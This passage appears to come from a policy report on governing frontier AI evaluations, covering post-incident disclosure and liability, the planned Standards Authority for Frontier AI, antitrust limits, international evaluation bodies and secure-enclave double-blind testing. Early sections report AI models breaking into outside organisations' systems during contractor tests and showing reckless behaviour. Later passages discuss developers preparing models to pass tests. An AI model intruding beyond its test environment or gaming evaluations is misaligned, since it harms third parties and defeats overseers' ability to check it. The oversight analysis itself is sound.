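Public disclosure depended on the clients. Google decided it did not need to announce its case because the model had caused no damage, and it says the three companies were informed. That is a reasonable argument about harm, but the fault also mattered to other organisations running similar tests. Anthropic's disclosure had already alerted them to the danger, so Google's silence probably did them little harm. But for about seven weeks after Google learned of the breaches, the public did not know that a fourth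 developer was affected.

Irregular, the contractor, did not correct this impression. In August it wrote that it had timed its report to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google had not yet commented. Irregular may have felt bound to keep Google's secret, but it could have done so with a vaguer sentence that did not mislead readers.

The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports complaints that Irregular gave no dates or total number of incidents. Irregular argued that the disclosures all concerned one issue from a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes three different scenarios in its first three cases. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that incidents with a common cause are still separate incidents. He is right, and the distinction matters most to the victims, because each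 has its own systems to repair.

Victims may not learn of an intrusion unless someone tells them. The first two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. Irregular and Google both say they made sure victims were informed, but neither says who contacted the victims or when. If the developer and the evaluator each assume the other will tell a victim, nobody may do so. The contract should therefore name one of them to contact victims and send the other a copy of the message.

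The October guidance asks organisations to meet their legal reporting duties, share details with the government voluntarily and inform the public as early as feasible. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga complains that the guidance addresses organisations that train or test agents and leaves out the outsiders those agents might attack. Mitiga has an interest in more such advice, but the complaint is fair, because a company that has never tested an AI agent has little reason to read the guidance.

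### Who is liable

In their public accounts, none of the companies says how their contracts divide the cost of a breach. Meta blamed Irregular, while Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Anthropic was describing how it reviews failures, so its statement is not an offer to pay.

California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general described as 80 incidents showing a loss of control, ITPro reports. The incidents include the Hugging Face intrusion, which came from OpenAI's own test. Even a ruling on that intrusion might not settle who is responsible when a contractor sets up the test environment.

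An outsider can't know which company configured the network, so it should be able to claim compensation from either. The developer and the evaluator could then split the cost according to who controlled the safeguard that failed. Irregular would probably owe most of the cost because of the open connection, and Anthropic would owe some because it failed to check. In UK AISI's case, the institute chose the settings, but the developers had allowed it to switch off their classifiers.

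Heavy liability could drive small evaluators out of the market and leave developers to test their own models. Insurance paid for mainly by the developers would reduce that danger, and the insurer would have a reason to inspect the test environment beforehand. But developers would then want some say in how the evaluator runs its tests, which could weaken the evaluator's independence.

The companies also disagree about how much the models contributed. Irregular says the incident shows nothing notable about any particular model, a conclusion that suits its clients. Anthropic first called its cases closer to an operational failure than a model failure, but its later assessment described biased reasoning and reckless behaviour. METR was still independently reviewing those cases in early October (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*).

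## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are working on a shared standards body that they tentatively call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. On 24 September 2026, The Information reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. OpenAI had confirmed on 15 September that it was working on such a body with the other two, according to The Straits Times. Most of the details come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that The Next Web had not verified the report when it published a summary.

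None of the three companies appears to have announced a launch since then. A later item on a news aggregator claims that they have formally launched the Authority, but this is unconfirmed without a statement from the companies, so as of early December 2026 the Authority is best treated as a plan.

Meanwhile the White House has set dates for the accord that six companies signed in September. On 3 December it announced that each company would hire an external auditor by the end of the month and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The planned Authority would decide who is qualified to audit an AI developer, but on this timetable the companies will probably have chosen their auditors before the Authority has any rules for them.

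### From a public–private body to a private one

The idea is older than the companies' plan. In April 2026 a contributor to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, proposed regulating AI through an industry-run body under federal supervision. The contributor modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. Google adopted the same structure in a policy framework it published in June.

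That month the US government gave developers a reason to want settled rules. Its export controls on Mythos and Fable froze the models overnight, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). OpenAI hoped to avoid the same treatment, so it agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted.

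Demis Hassabis, who ran Google DeepMind at the time, published his own plan on 14 July. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed an American standards body that would work in roughly this order:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold. Any model that reaches the threshold counts as a frontier model, whatever its country of origin and whether or not its weights are public.
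2. The developer voluntarily shares the model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests it for dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards. Federal agencies and the US National Labs help where national security is involved.
4. The developer and the body work together on any critical vulnerabilities that appear after release.
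5. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.

A full 30 days contains 20 to 22 weekdays, just about enough for the 20 business days in the AEF-1 standard. But "up to" 30 days allows a developer to hand over its model a week before launch.

Someone has to measure a model against the threshold before anyone knows whether it counts as a frontier model, and at first that would presumably be the developer. A company that wanted to avoid a review could put little effort into getting its model's best score. The body could guard against this by rerunning the benchmarks on any model that scored close to the threshold.

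Hassabis wanted to update the tests perhaps every three months. Developers would initially advise on them, but the body would eventually write its own held-out tests. Until then, companies would be helping to design the tests used on their own models. That may be unavoidable, because they have much of the expertise, but it's a reason not to put much weight on the first results.

He also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. He told Axios that he wanted a board with an independent majority and hoped the body would be operating before the end of the year.

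Microsoft's Satya Nadella, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk praised the plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a model's release. Altman preferred an international forum led by the United States.

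The White House took up the FINRA version. Within days of Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for such a regulator and that the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it (Lawfare). Officials also drafted an executive order for a public–private body.

The order then stalled. 李 writes in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's report, that this happened because Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the order. Stan says only that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration, which may describe the same setback. The White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became further involved.

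The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that the three were already talking before Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. But Hassabis, Amodei and Altman had each asked for a body with some government backing, so the Authority looks like a fallback. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has also called on the government to set formal safety standards and create a regulator.

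Hassabis gave up running Google's AI work in August. He remains DeepMind's chair and says he will spend more of his time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

### What the Authority would do

李 lists four functions. None of them comes with published rules, so what follows about how each might work is partly inference.

The Authority would help third parties test models before release. It would probably help most by setting a minimum testing period. No such minimum applied when OpenAI gave SecureBio four days with GPT-6 Astra.

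**Incident reports.** The Authority would write rules on how developers report safety or security failures. After the breaches in Irregular's tests, each developer decided for itself when to tell the public. A common rule could set one deadline for warning other companies that use the same test environment and a later one for telling the public.

**Defining voluntary commitments.** Developers have made many promises that are too vague to check. The White House accord is only 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* (2026), and does not say how much an external auditor must be allowed to see. The Authority could specify the auditor's access, the length of the audit and what the auditor may publish, so that people could tell whether a company had broken its promise.

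The Authority would certify the organisations and people who audit developers. This could be its strongest power, because if developers accept only certified auditors, the Authority can put an evaluator out of business by refusing to certify it. An evaluator that has annoyed one of the founding companies would have reason to fear being refused.

The working group has discussed candidates for the leading posts. ETV Bharat reports that the companies approached Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, about becoming chief executive. Possible science advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded and runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. 李 cautions that the group had not approached everyone on its list and that some may no longer be under consideration.

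Barnes and Christiano both know the subject well, but both would have conflicts of interest. Barnes would be advising a body that certifies her own organisation and its competitors. Christiano already advises the government centre whose work the Authority might duplicate, and has a duty to a foundation connected with one of the companies under test. Each could recuse themselves from particular decisions, but the Authority might struggle to find replacements without such ties in so small a field.

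### Whether it would run tests itself

As of September, the working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself or leave that to others. If it only set standards, it would need a modest staff and no access to unreleased models. Outside evaluators and CAISI would run the tests, and the Authority would check that they had followed its procedures.

A body that tests models itself needs far more, because it has to hire scarce specialists, pay for computing time and persuade each company to show an unreleased model to an organisation that its competitors help to run. In return, the members' scores would be comparable.

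Some members of the group think that CAISI lacks the resources to test increasingly complex models and want to add further tests to the ones it already runs. The centre's small budget is some evidence for this, as is the resignation of its director, Chris Fall, in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). But if CAISI is too weak, that is at least as good a reason to strengthen it as to build a private tester, and a private tester would give the companies much more say over the tests.

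Nobody has settled how CAISI and the Authority would divide the work. They could split it by subject. CAISI, which can test in classified settings, might take nuclear, biological and cyber risks, while the Authority studied deception or resistance to oversight. A private body would find it hard to assess those first three risks alone, because its staff would need security clearances and access to secrets that only a government can grant.

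Splitting the subjects between the two bodies would leave no second opinion on any of them. If both bodies tested the same dangerous ability, it would be difficult to fit both tests into the time the developer allows. For example, if each body needs 12 working days and the developer allows 20, testing one after the other would take too long, at 24 days. The bodies would have to work at the same time on the same frozen version of the model, and the developer would have to support two teams at once.

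Control of the test questions matters more if the Authority tests models itself. If staff from the three founding companies helped write the questions, the founders would have an unfair advantage over Meta or a new competitor. The Authority would therefore need permanent staff who write the held-out questions and do not report to any member.

### What FINRA has that the Authority would lack

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, watches the markets for manipulation and insider trading, licenses people who sell securities and resolves disputes, according to Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026). It is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees and supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency.

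| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Public members outnumber industry members | Independent majority, with industry, government and open-source representatives | Not settled |
| Funding | Members' fees | Mostly from industry | Not published; presumably the companies |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokers who deal with the public | Voluntary review at first, compulsory later | Not settled |
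| Supervision | SEC | US government | None planned |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | No access to the US market for a model that fails | Not set out |

The companies could copy the first two rows by themselves, by writing a charter that gives outsiders most of the board's seats and by paying the bills. But outside directors would not be very independent if the companies could choose and remove them. FINRA's member firms elect some of the industry directors but do not choose the public majority.

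The companies cannot copy compulsory membership or supervision from FINRA. Federal law requires nearly every broker who deals with the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that FINRA expels loses its business. A developer that left the Authority could keep selling its models.

The SEC also protects FINRA's members and the public from FINRA. It has to approve most of FINRA's rules, and a broker who thinks a penalty is unfair can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. If the Authority wrote a rule that suited its founders, no public agency would have to approve it first. A small developer that failed an unfair test would have nowhere to appeal, except perhaps to a court.

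The small number of members makes this worse. FINRA oversees roughly 3,000 firms, so it can risk angering any one of them. If the Authority's three founders paid equal shares and one left, the budget would fall by a third, and the chief executive would know that when deciding whether to publish a bad result. An endowment would reduce the pressure, as would fees that each company commits to for several years whether or not it remains a member.

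Large customers and insurers might partly make up for the lack of compulsion by refusing to deal with developers that the Authority had not approved. This would work only if they trusted the Authority's judgement and it publicly named the developers that failed.

The comparison is also loose because FINRA mostly checks conduct against written rules, such as whether a broker kept proper records. There is not yet an agreed test for whether a model is likely to deceive its users, or an agreed pass mark. Hassabis allowed for this by proposing that reviews be voluntary until the method had been shown to work, after which the government would make them compulsory. The Authority has no such second stage.

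David Robinson, who recently left a leading post on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that self-policing is "no substitute for hard law" and leaves companies a lot of freedom. He was talking about the White House accord, but his objection applies equally to the Authority. He added that new generations of models are now only weeks apart, which also makes it harder to wait for Congress. The better argument for the Authority is that it could start sooner than a regulator and later hand its tests over to one.

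### Meta and the makers of open models

Zuckerberg thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products and that no central body, public or private, should govern AI. He believes developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Huang calls safety an engineering problem for companies to solve themselves.

Zuckerberg's argument is strongest for harm to a company's own customers, who can leave, and weak for harm to outsiders. The organisations whose systems the developers' models broke into during tests in 2026 were not choosing between AI suppliers. Most of the damage that a stolen or misused model could do would also fall on people who had never bought anything from its developer.

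According to 李, Meta and many developers of open models would probably not face the Authority's first round of assessments. They could come under its standards later if their models became capable enough, as measured by benchmarks the Authority would choose. The Authority's founders sell access to closed models and compete directly with companies that give theirs away, so a threshold or test that looks technical could have large commercial effects.

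Some people in the industry fear that the Authority will become a barrier to entry and that open-model developers will have no part in writing the standards. Open models do need more careful testing before release, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a developer that runs its model on its own servers can correct a fault later. But this difference does not justify a test that only a company with its own servers can pass, such as a requirement to monitor every user.

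Companies have used private standards bodies to exclude competitors before. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court considered a vote at an association that wrote a widely used electrical code. Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects wiring, had packed the meeting with new members to keep plastic conduit, which they said was dangerous, out of the code. The Court held that they could be liable under antitrust law because they had an economic interest in the result and had manipulated a process meant to judge technical merit.

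Hassabis had proposed some protection against this by exempting models below the threshold, including those of startups and academics, and giving open-source representatives seats on the board. The companies have not said whether the Authority would do the same.

### Antitrust limits on what rivals can share

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. An agreement to use a shared safety test does not normally do this, and industries often write technical standards together. The legal risk depends on what the companies learn about one another and what they agree to do in response.

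If the Authority tested one member's unreleased model and sent the full results to the other two, they would learn what the model can do and roughly when it will go on sale, and could adjust their prices and launch dates. The Authority can avoid this by giving detailed results only to the company that made the model. The other two could receive a warning about a specific danger, with commercial details removed, or wait for a public summary.

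An agreement to delay releases is much riskier. If three companies that supply a large part of the market promise each other not to release a model before March, they are agreeing to restrict supply, whatever their motive. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument because antitrust law does not let competitors decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous.

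The coordinated slowdown in Hassabis's proposal would be the hardest part for a private body to carry out. The Authority could instead publish a safety standard and let each company decide independently whether its model met it. Companies might still delay their models for their own reasons. But this arrangement would not help in the situation that worries Amodei, where every developer would prefer to slow down but none will do so without a promise from the others.

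Government supervision could have solved part of this. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court let the exchange's members fix their commission rates because Congress had given the SEC the power to supervise those rates. That antitrust immunity rested on an act of Congress, so an AI standards body under an executive order would not automatically have received it. The Authority has no supervisor, so its claim to immunity is even weaker.

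Amodei proposes a narrow antitrust waiver that would let the leading developers coordinate on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law. He said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that doing so could look like "moat digging", where established companies seek rules that keep newcomers out.

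Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, because compliance costs matter less to a large company than to a small one, but it is a stronger reason to reject a broad exemption than a narrow one. Congress could, for example, protect the exchange of information about specified dangers, exclude information about prices and customers, require a public record of each agreement to delay, and let the protection expire after two years unless it voted to renew it. Congress would probably have to create the exemption, because private companies can also sue over antitrust violations and a promise of leniency from Ferguson would not bind them.

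Musk has suggested that competing developers test one another's models before release (Fladgate). OpenAI and Anthropic avoided most of the antitrust difficulty in 2025 by testing models that were already public. Under Musk's proposal, each company would see its rival's next product, so the companies would need either an antitrust waiver or a shared evaluator to run the tests for them.

### What the Frontier Model Forum already shares

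The same companies already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, a safety organisation. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum studies safety practices and publishes guidance, but it does not license auditors or decide whether a model is fit for release.

In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

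- vulnerabilities, such as a way to get around a model's safeguards;
- threats, such as attempts to steal or misuse a model;
- capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale.

Under these terms, a member that finds a new jailbreak can warn the others, who can check whether their own models have the same weakness. Sharing these warnings is fairly easy to defend under antitrust law because it helps every company protect its users without revealing any company's product plans. Each member also has a reason to take part, since it receives warnings from the rest.

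Each member of the Forum's exchange decides when it has found something worth sharing, and the others may never know what it withheld. The Authority's incident rules could replace some of that discretion with definitions and deadlines. If the rules required reports to the public or to governments, they would also inform people outside the Forum.

Meta objects to the Authority but belongs to the Forum, which suggests that it accepts some cooperation. It has been willing to exchange warnings with its competitors, but it does not want them to help decide when its models are safe enough to release. The Authority could let companies that reject its tests adopt its incident rules. Meta could then share reports of a common fault without accepting the Authority's other requirements.

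李 reports that one person who worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the underlying problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new institution. The founders could easily respond to this doubt by publishing the Authority's charter before its launch, including what it will do when one of the three fails a test.

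## Designs for an international AI evaluation body

The Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would start with those three American companies, but researchers have also designed bodies that could serve many countries. One of the earliest designs, *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023), proposed that developers and outside evaluators join one organisation. Two later designs cover parts of such a body's work. Thurnherr and colleagues wrote an Oxford memo on how governments should decide who develops each test. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed a fund that would choose and pay the assessors.

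| | Consortium | Oxford memo | Assessment fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests | The consortium sets standards and assigns evaluators | Governments decide who should develop each test | The fund approves methods and picks assessors |
| Who holds the models | Presumably the developers | The developers | The developers |
| Who receives results | Evaluators recommend approval or rejection, and warn other evaluators and developers of new dangers | Governments could require full reports for themselves and redacted ones for the public | Not set out |
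| Who pays | Undecided: developers, governments or both | Governments, foundations or developers | Developers, perhaps with charitable money |
| Who votes | Possibly only members without a conflict of interest | No common vote | Not set out |

### A consortium that assigns the evaluators

Gruetzemacher and colleagues worried that developers who could pick their own evaluators would pick lenient ones. In their design, a developer would apply to the consortium before training a large model. The consortium would class the model as "frontier" (among the most powerful yet) or "fringe" (similar to the previous generation), based mainly on how much computing power the training needed. Both would face equally strict tests, but only frontier models would need continuous red-teaming to look for dangers that nobody had predicted. As the technology advanced, frontier models would become fringe models,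 and the best evaluators could move on to newer ones.

The consortium would certify evaluators for particular risks, such as biology or cyberattacks, and divide the work on each frontier model among them, rather than run the tests itself. It might also fix the price of each kind of test, so that evaluators could not win work by offering cheaper, less thorough tests and would have a reason to cover neglected risks. According to the proposal, fixing prices might require an exception to American antitrust law. Another option in the proposal is to hide the evaluators' names from developers, though this may be unrealistic because the two groups know each other so well.

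Developers could join as passive members, with no part in writing standards or making decisions. This would keep them from controlling their own tests, but the consortium would need to define conflicts of interest carefully. Many evaluators depend on developers for access or fees, so a strict definition could leave few active members.

For funding, the proposal points to CERN, the European physics laboratory, where each member state pays in proportion to the size of its economy but has only one vote. Suppose three countries with economies of $20 trillion, $4 trillion and $1 trillion shared an evaluator on these terms. The largest would pay 80% of the budget, but the other two could outvote it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that CERN's larger contributors have sometimes sought influence to match their payments but mostly failed.

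Parts of this plan now exist separately. The network of government institutes writes common guidance, AEF-1 sets a standard for evaluators, and the planned Authority would certify them. But developers still choose their own evaluators, as OpenAI did in November 2026, which is the arrangement that most worried Gruetzemacher and colleagues.

### Who should write a test, and who should pay for it

The Oxford memo sorts possible test developers in two steps. A government first asks who has the expertise, security clearances, model access and money to develop a test. It then asks which of these candidates would be quick and independent enough for the danger in question. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, the government should check whether it could detect a bad test, and how long that would take.

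The memo applies this to a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon. Such a test may need classified information and deep access to the model, so a government institute should develop it. A test of whether a model helps people misuse public biological information needs rare experts but probably no secret information, so governments should fund several outside groups and perhaps also require companies to develop tests that others can verify. The memo recommends the same for tests of cyber misuse that need only ordinary queries.

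Government institutes could also negotiate with developers on behalf of outside evaluators. Evaluators would then rely less on staying friendly with each company, and the government would see what the contracts allowed. But Thurnherr and colleagues don't want everything to depend on the institutes, because a budget cut could turn an institute into a "single point of failure". They prefer a market of evaluators with several sources of funding.

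Koivula and Tlaie's fund is one such source. They compare AI assessors with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while it was supposed to be auditing Enron's accounts. To avoid such ties, they propose that each leading AI company pay the fund perhaps 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. A company that spends $19 billion would pay about $10 million, which would match CAISI's annual budget, and one that spends $100 billion would pay $50 million.

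An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. It would move assessors to a different company after a set period and give them a protected way to report interference. The Frontier Model Forum would bring the founders together and provide the initial funding.

This would remove much of an assessor's financial reason to please a particular company. But the company could still withhold access, and it would presumably calculate its own contribution, since few outsiders could tell how much of a new data centre was for general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie accept that money isn't enough, and also call for accreditation, liability laws and insurance discounts for companies that undergo credible assessments.

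### The US–China channel

On 10 November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American talks with China would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight. *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the two governments also plan a channel for rapid warnings about serious AI incidents. This channel probably comes first because it doesn't require a joint budget, a vote or access to the other side's models.

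Joint testing would be much harder. In September three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of stealing the output of American models to improve their own. China denied the accusation (The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). The two countries also give outsiders different roles. The analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s* that Chinese regulators can inspect a company's training data and algorithms, but that China's rules do not give an independent evaluator a continuing role inside a laboratory.

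The governments could agree on how to describe a test, run it separately on their own countries' models and exchange the scores. But neither could tell whether the other had run the test properly. To check, one side would normally have to hand over its model or the other would have to hand over its questions.

### Hiding the model and the test from each other

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this a mutual privacy problem. A privacy problem exists when the evaluator wants some information that the developer wants to hide, and it is mutual when the developer also wants some information that the evaluator wants to hide.

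The developer wants to hide its weights, architectural details and training methods, though some of this information would help the evaluator understand the results. The evaluator wants to hide its held-out test set and sometimes its scoring method. The developer also wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits and keeping information secure. It doesn't strictly need to see the questions for this, but the easiest way to get that assurance is to watch the test, which reveals them.

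Most outside tests run on the developer's own servers, which could expose the questions to the developer. For this reason, the makers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and withheld the fully secret ones.

A developer that knows the test can also prepare for it. Volkswagen programmed cars to recognise an official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and to pollute less during it. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an AI developer could do something similar more easily, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and still controls the model.

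Hiding the test from the developer limits how much the developer can help the evaluators. After an early outside evaluation, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers can give evaluators more access and information instead, even if the evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the company already knows. Some critics want the public to be able to scrutinise tests. Bucknall and colleagues answer that an accreditation body could check the evaluators, and that less sensitive tests could be more open.

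Three proposed methods could protect both sides. A neutral intermediary could see everything and tell each side only what it needs to know. Cryptography could prove facts about a test without revealing the details, though most work so far protects only the model. Hardware could hold the model and the questions where neither side can read them.

### One evaluation inside a secure enclave

A secure enclave is hardware that runs code while encrypting everything it holds in memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how a developer and an evaluator can use one together:

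1. **Preparation.** The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers its questions and scoring code. If their code has to fit together closely, each can give the other a fake model or test set to practise on.
2. **Launch.** One side starts the enclave, usually on a rented cloud computer, and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special power.
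3. **Attestation.** As the software loads, the chip calculates a fingerprint of each layer, a number that changes if anyone alters the code. It signs the fingerprints with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip.
4. **Checking.** Each side confirms that the signature comes from a genuine chip and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects. It also sends a random number that must appear in the signed report, so that nobody can reuse an old report. If anything fails to match, it doesn't upload its secrets.
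5. **Loading.** The developer sends its weights and the evaluator its questions, over encrypted connections. Each also sends its code and can black out the parts that contain trade secrets. A program checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
6. **Approval.** Each side reads the other's code, apart from the blacked-out parts. Nothing runs until both approve.
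7. **Release.** The enclave runs the test, sends the result to whichever side the parties have agreed on, and shuts down.

A fingerprint is useful only if somebody knows which code produced it. The software's source code should therefore be public, and anyone who rebuilds the software should get the same fingerprint. An evaluator can then check the fingerprint by rebuilding the software or asking someone it trusts to do so.

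Attestation shows which software is running, but the developer still decides which weights to load and could load a safer version of the model than the one it sells. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version a unique identifier that reveals nothing about the model, and later using cryptography to prove that the tested and released versions match.

### From five rows to an unreleased test set

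In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that makes software for using data without seeing it, ran a trial of a secure enclave with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. Both organisations used public material in place of their secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that Anthropic supplied GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and UK AISI supplied five rows of a biology dataset. The enclave ran on one Nvidia H100 chip in Microsoft's cloud.

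The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everybody on the same call. Moving the files, running the test and delivering the result took only 71 seconds, and the participants spent the rest of the time preparing and approving the work. The trial showed that two organisations could complete the procedure together, but it involved no real secrets. It also revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator, which a company with a secret architecture would not accept.

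The next trial protected real secrets, namely a company's model weights and the evaluators' questions. On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced tests of a Gemini Flash Lite model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used questions about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm from MLCommons, which makes AI benchmarks. No model had processed these questions before. Singapore's institute then ran its own questions about harmful content in Singapore, so a government could test a foreign company's model without showing the company its test. Neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

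Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google or its partners in the trial, do not give the model's size, its scores or the cost of the run. They report under 5% extra computing. The test ran on a single H100 with 80 GB of memory. If all the weights were stored in that memory at two bytes per parameter, the model had at most about 40 billion parameters. At that precision, a model with a trillion parameters would need 25 such chips just to hold its weights. Nobody has yet shown that the procedure works across such a cluster, where the timing of messages between chips could reveal something about the model.

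The trial also fell short of the procedure's own standard for inspection. Rewriting Gemini to run entirely on public code would have taken too much engineering, so some of Google's code remained closed to inspection and was not on the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also could not rebuild every layer of the software to check its fingerprint.

Developing the technology has been expensive. OpenMined received a two-year, $10.9 million grant for this work, according to Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation*. But Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review. A standing international body could reduce that time by negotiating one contract and approving one set of software for all its members.

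*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) goes further and proposes hardware that could prove a developer had run particular tests at regular intervals during training. An international body could then learn about a dangerous ability before the model was finished, without having a copy of it.

### Would powerful states accept a common vote?

A government with leading AI companies has a good reason to refuse a one-country, one-vote rule. CERN's members decide which physics experiments to fund, but members of an AI evaluation body might vote on whether to test a model that one of them regards as a military secret. The White House has already asked American developers not to give their newest models to Britain, a close ally, until the US government has tested them.

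Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest starting an international body with a few willing evaluators and at least one developer, or with separate national consortia that cooperate later, though they do not claim to have solved the problem. They warn that international bodies often fail, either because they never grow or because they become "zombies" that achieve little after their best staff leave or member states take control.

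Developers may also hesitate to let outsiders test what their models can do. Google DeepMind researchers suggested in 2023 that outsiders should assess systemic risks, meaning those to wider society, but that a company's own staff were best placed to test a model's abilities. One reason was that outsiders would not understand the new components in an unreleased model. Gruetzemacher and colleagues replied that states let international inspectors into nuclear plants that are just as sensitive. This shows that such inspection is possible, but nuclear inspectors work under treaties. Google DeepMind's own trial with AVERI and Singapore is better evidence that an AI company can accept outside tests.

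An enclave needs no common vote, because each side must approve the code before it runs. But this gives each side a veto, so a developer could reject any test its model might fail. An international body could limit the damage by publishing every refusal and the reason for it. It could also let members vote on reporting standards while each kept a veto over tests of its own country's models. Large states would find this easier to accept, but any state could then block the tests whose results it most wanted to hide.

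### Tests that teach dangerous methods

A good test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain information that would help a person build one. If ten governments share the test, it could be stolen from any of them. Thurnherr and colleagues would keep the most sensitive tests inside government, but they warn against overestimating how many tests need this protection. Many biological tests can cover ordinary laboratory skills, such as working out why an experiment failed, without describing a weapon.

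An enclave lets one country test another country's model without revealing the questions, but the answers may still be unsafe to share. If an evaluator asks how to make a virus spread more easily, the full reply would give it dangerous information. The evaluator could also train its own model on a large collection of replies, which the US accuses Chinese companies of doing.

The parties could agree to release only a score. The enclave would then have to score the answers automatically, whereas AVERI's staff evaluated Gemini's answers themselves. Mistakes would also be harder to find, because nobody could read an answer that the scoring program misjudged. As a compromise, a small group with clearance from both countries could read a random sample of the answers at a secure site.

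### Trusting the chip maker

With an enclave, each party has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the other party. If the manufacturer leaks the secrets stored in the chip or misuses its signing keys, the attestation is worthless. Outsiders also can't inspect the lowest layers of the chip's software.

Trask and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to work together to defeat the protection. The chip's closed software is also the same for every customer, so a cloud company cannot alter it to attack one evaluator. These are good answers when two companies rent a computer from a third. They were weaker in the Gemini trial, because Google supplied the model, the cloud and the service that checked the attestation. The 2024 trial had a better arrangement, because Microsoft supplied the cloud and had no part in the test.

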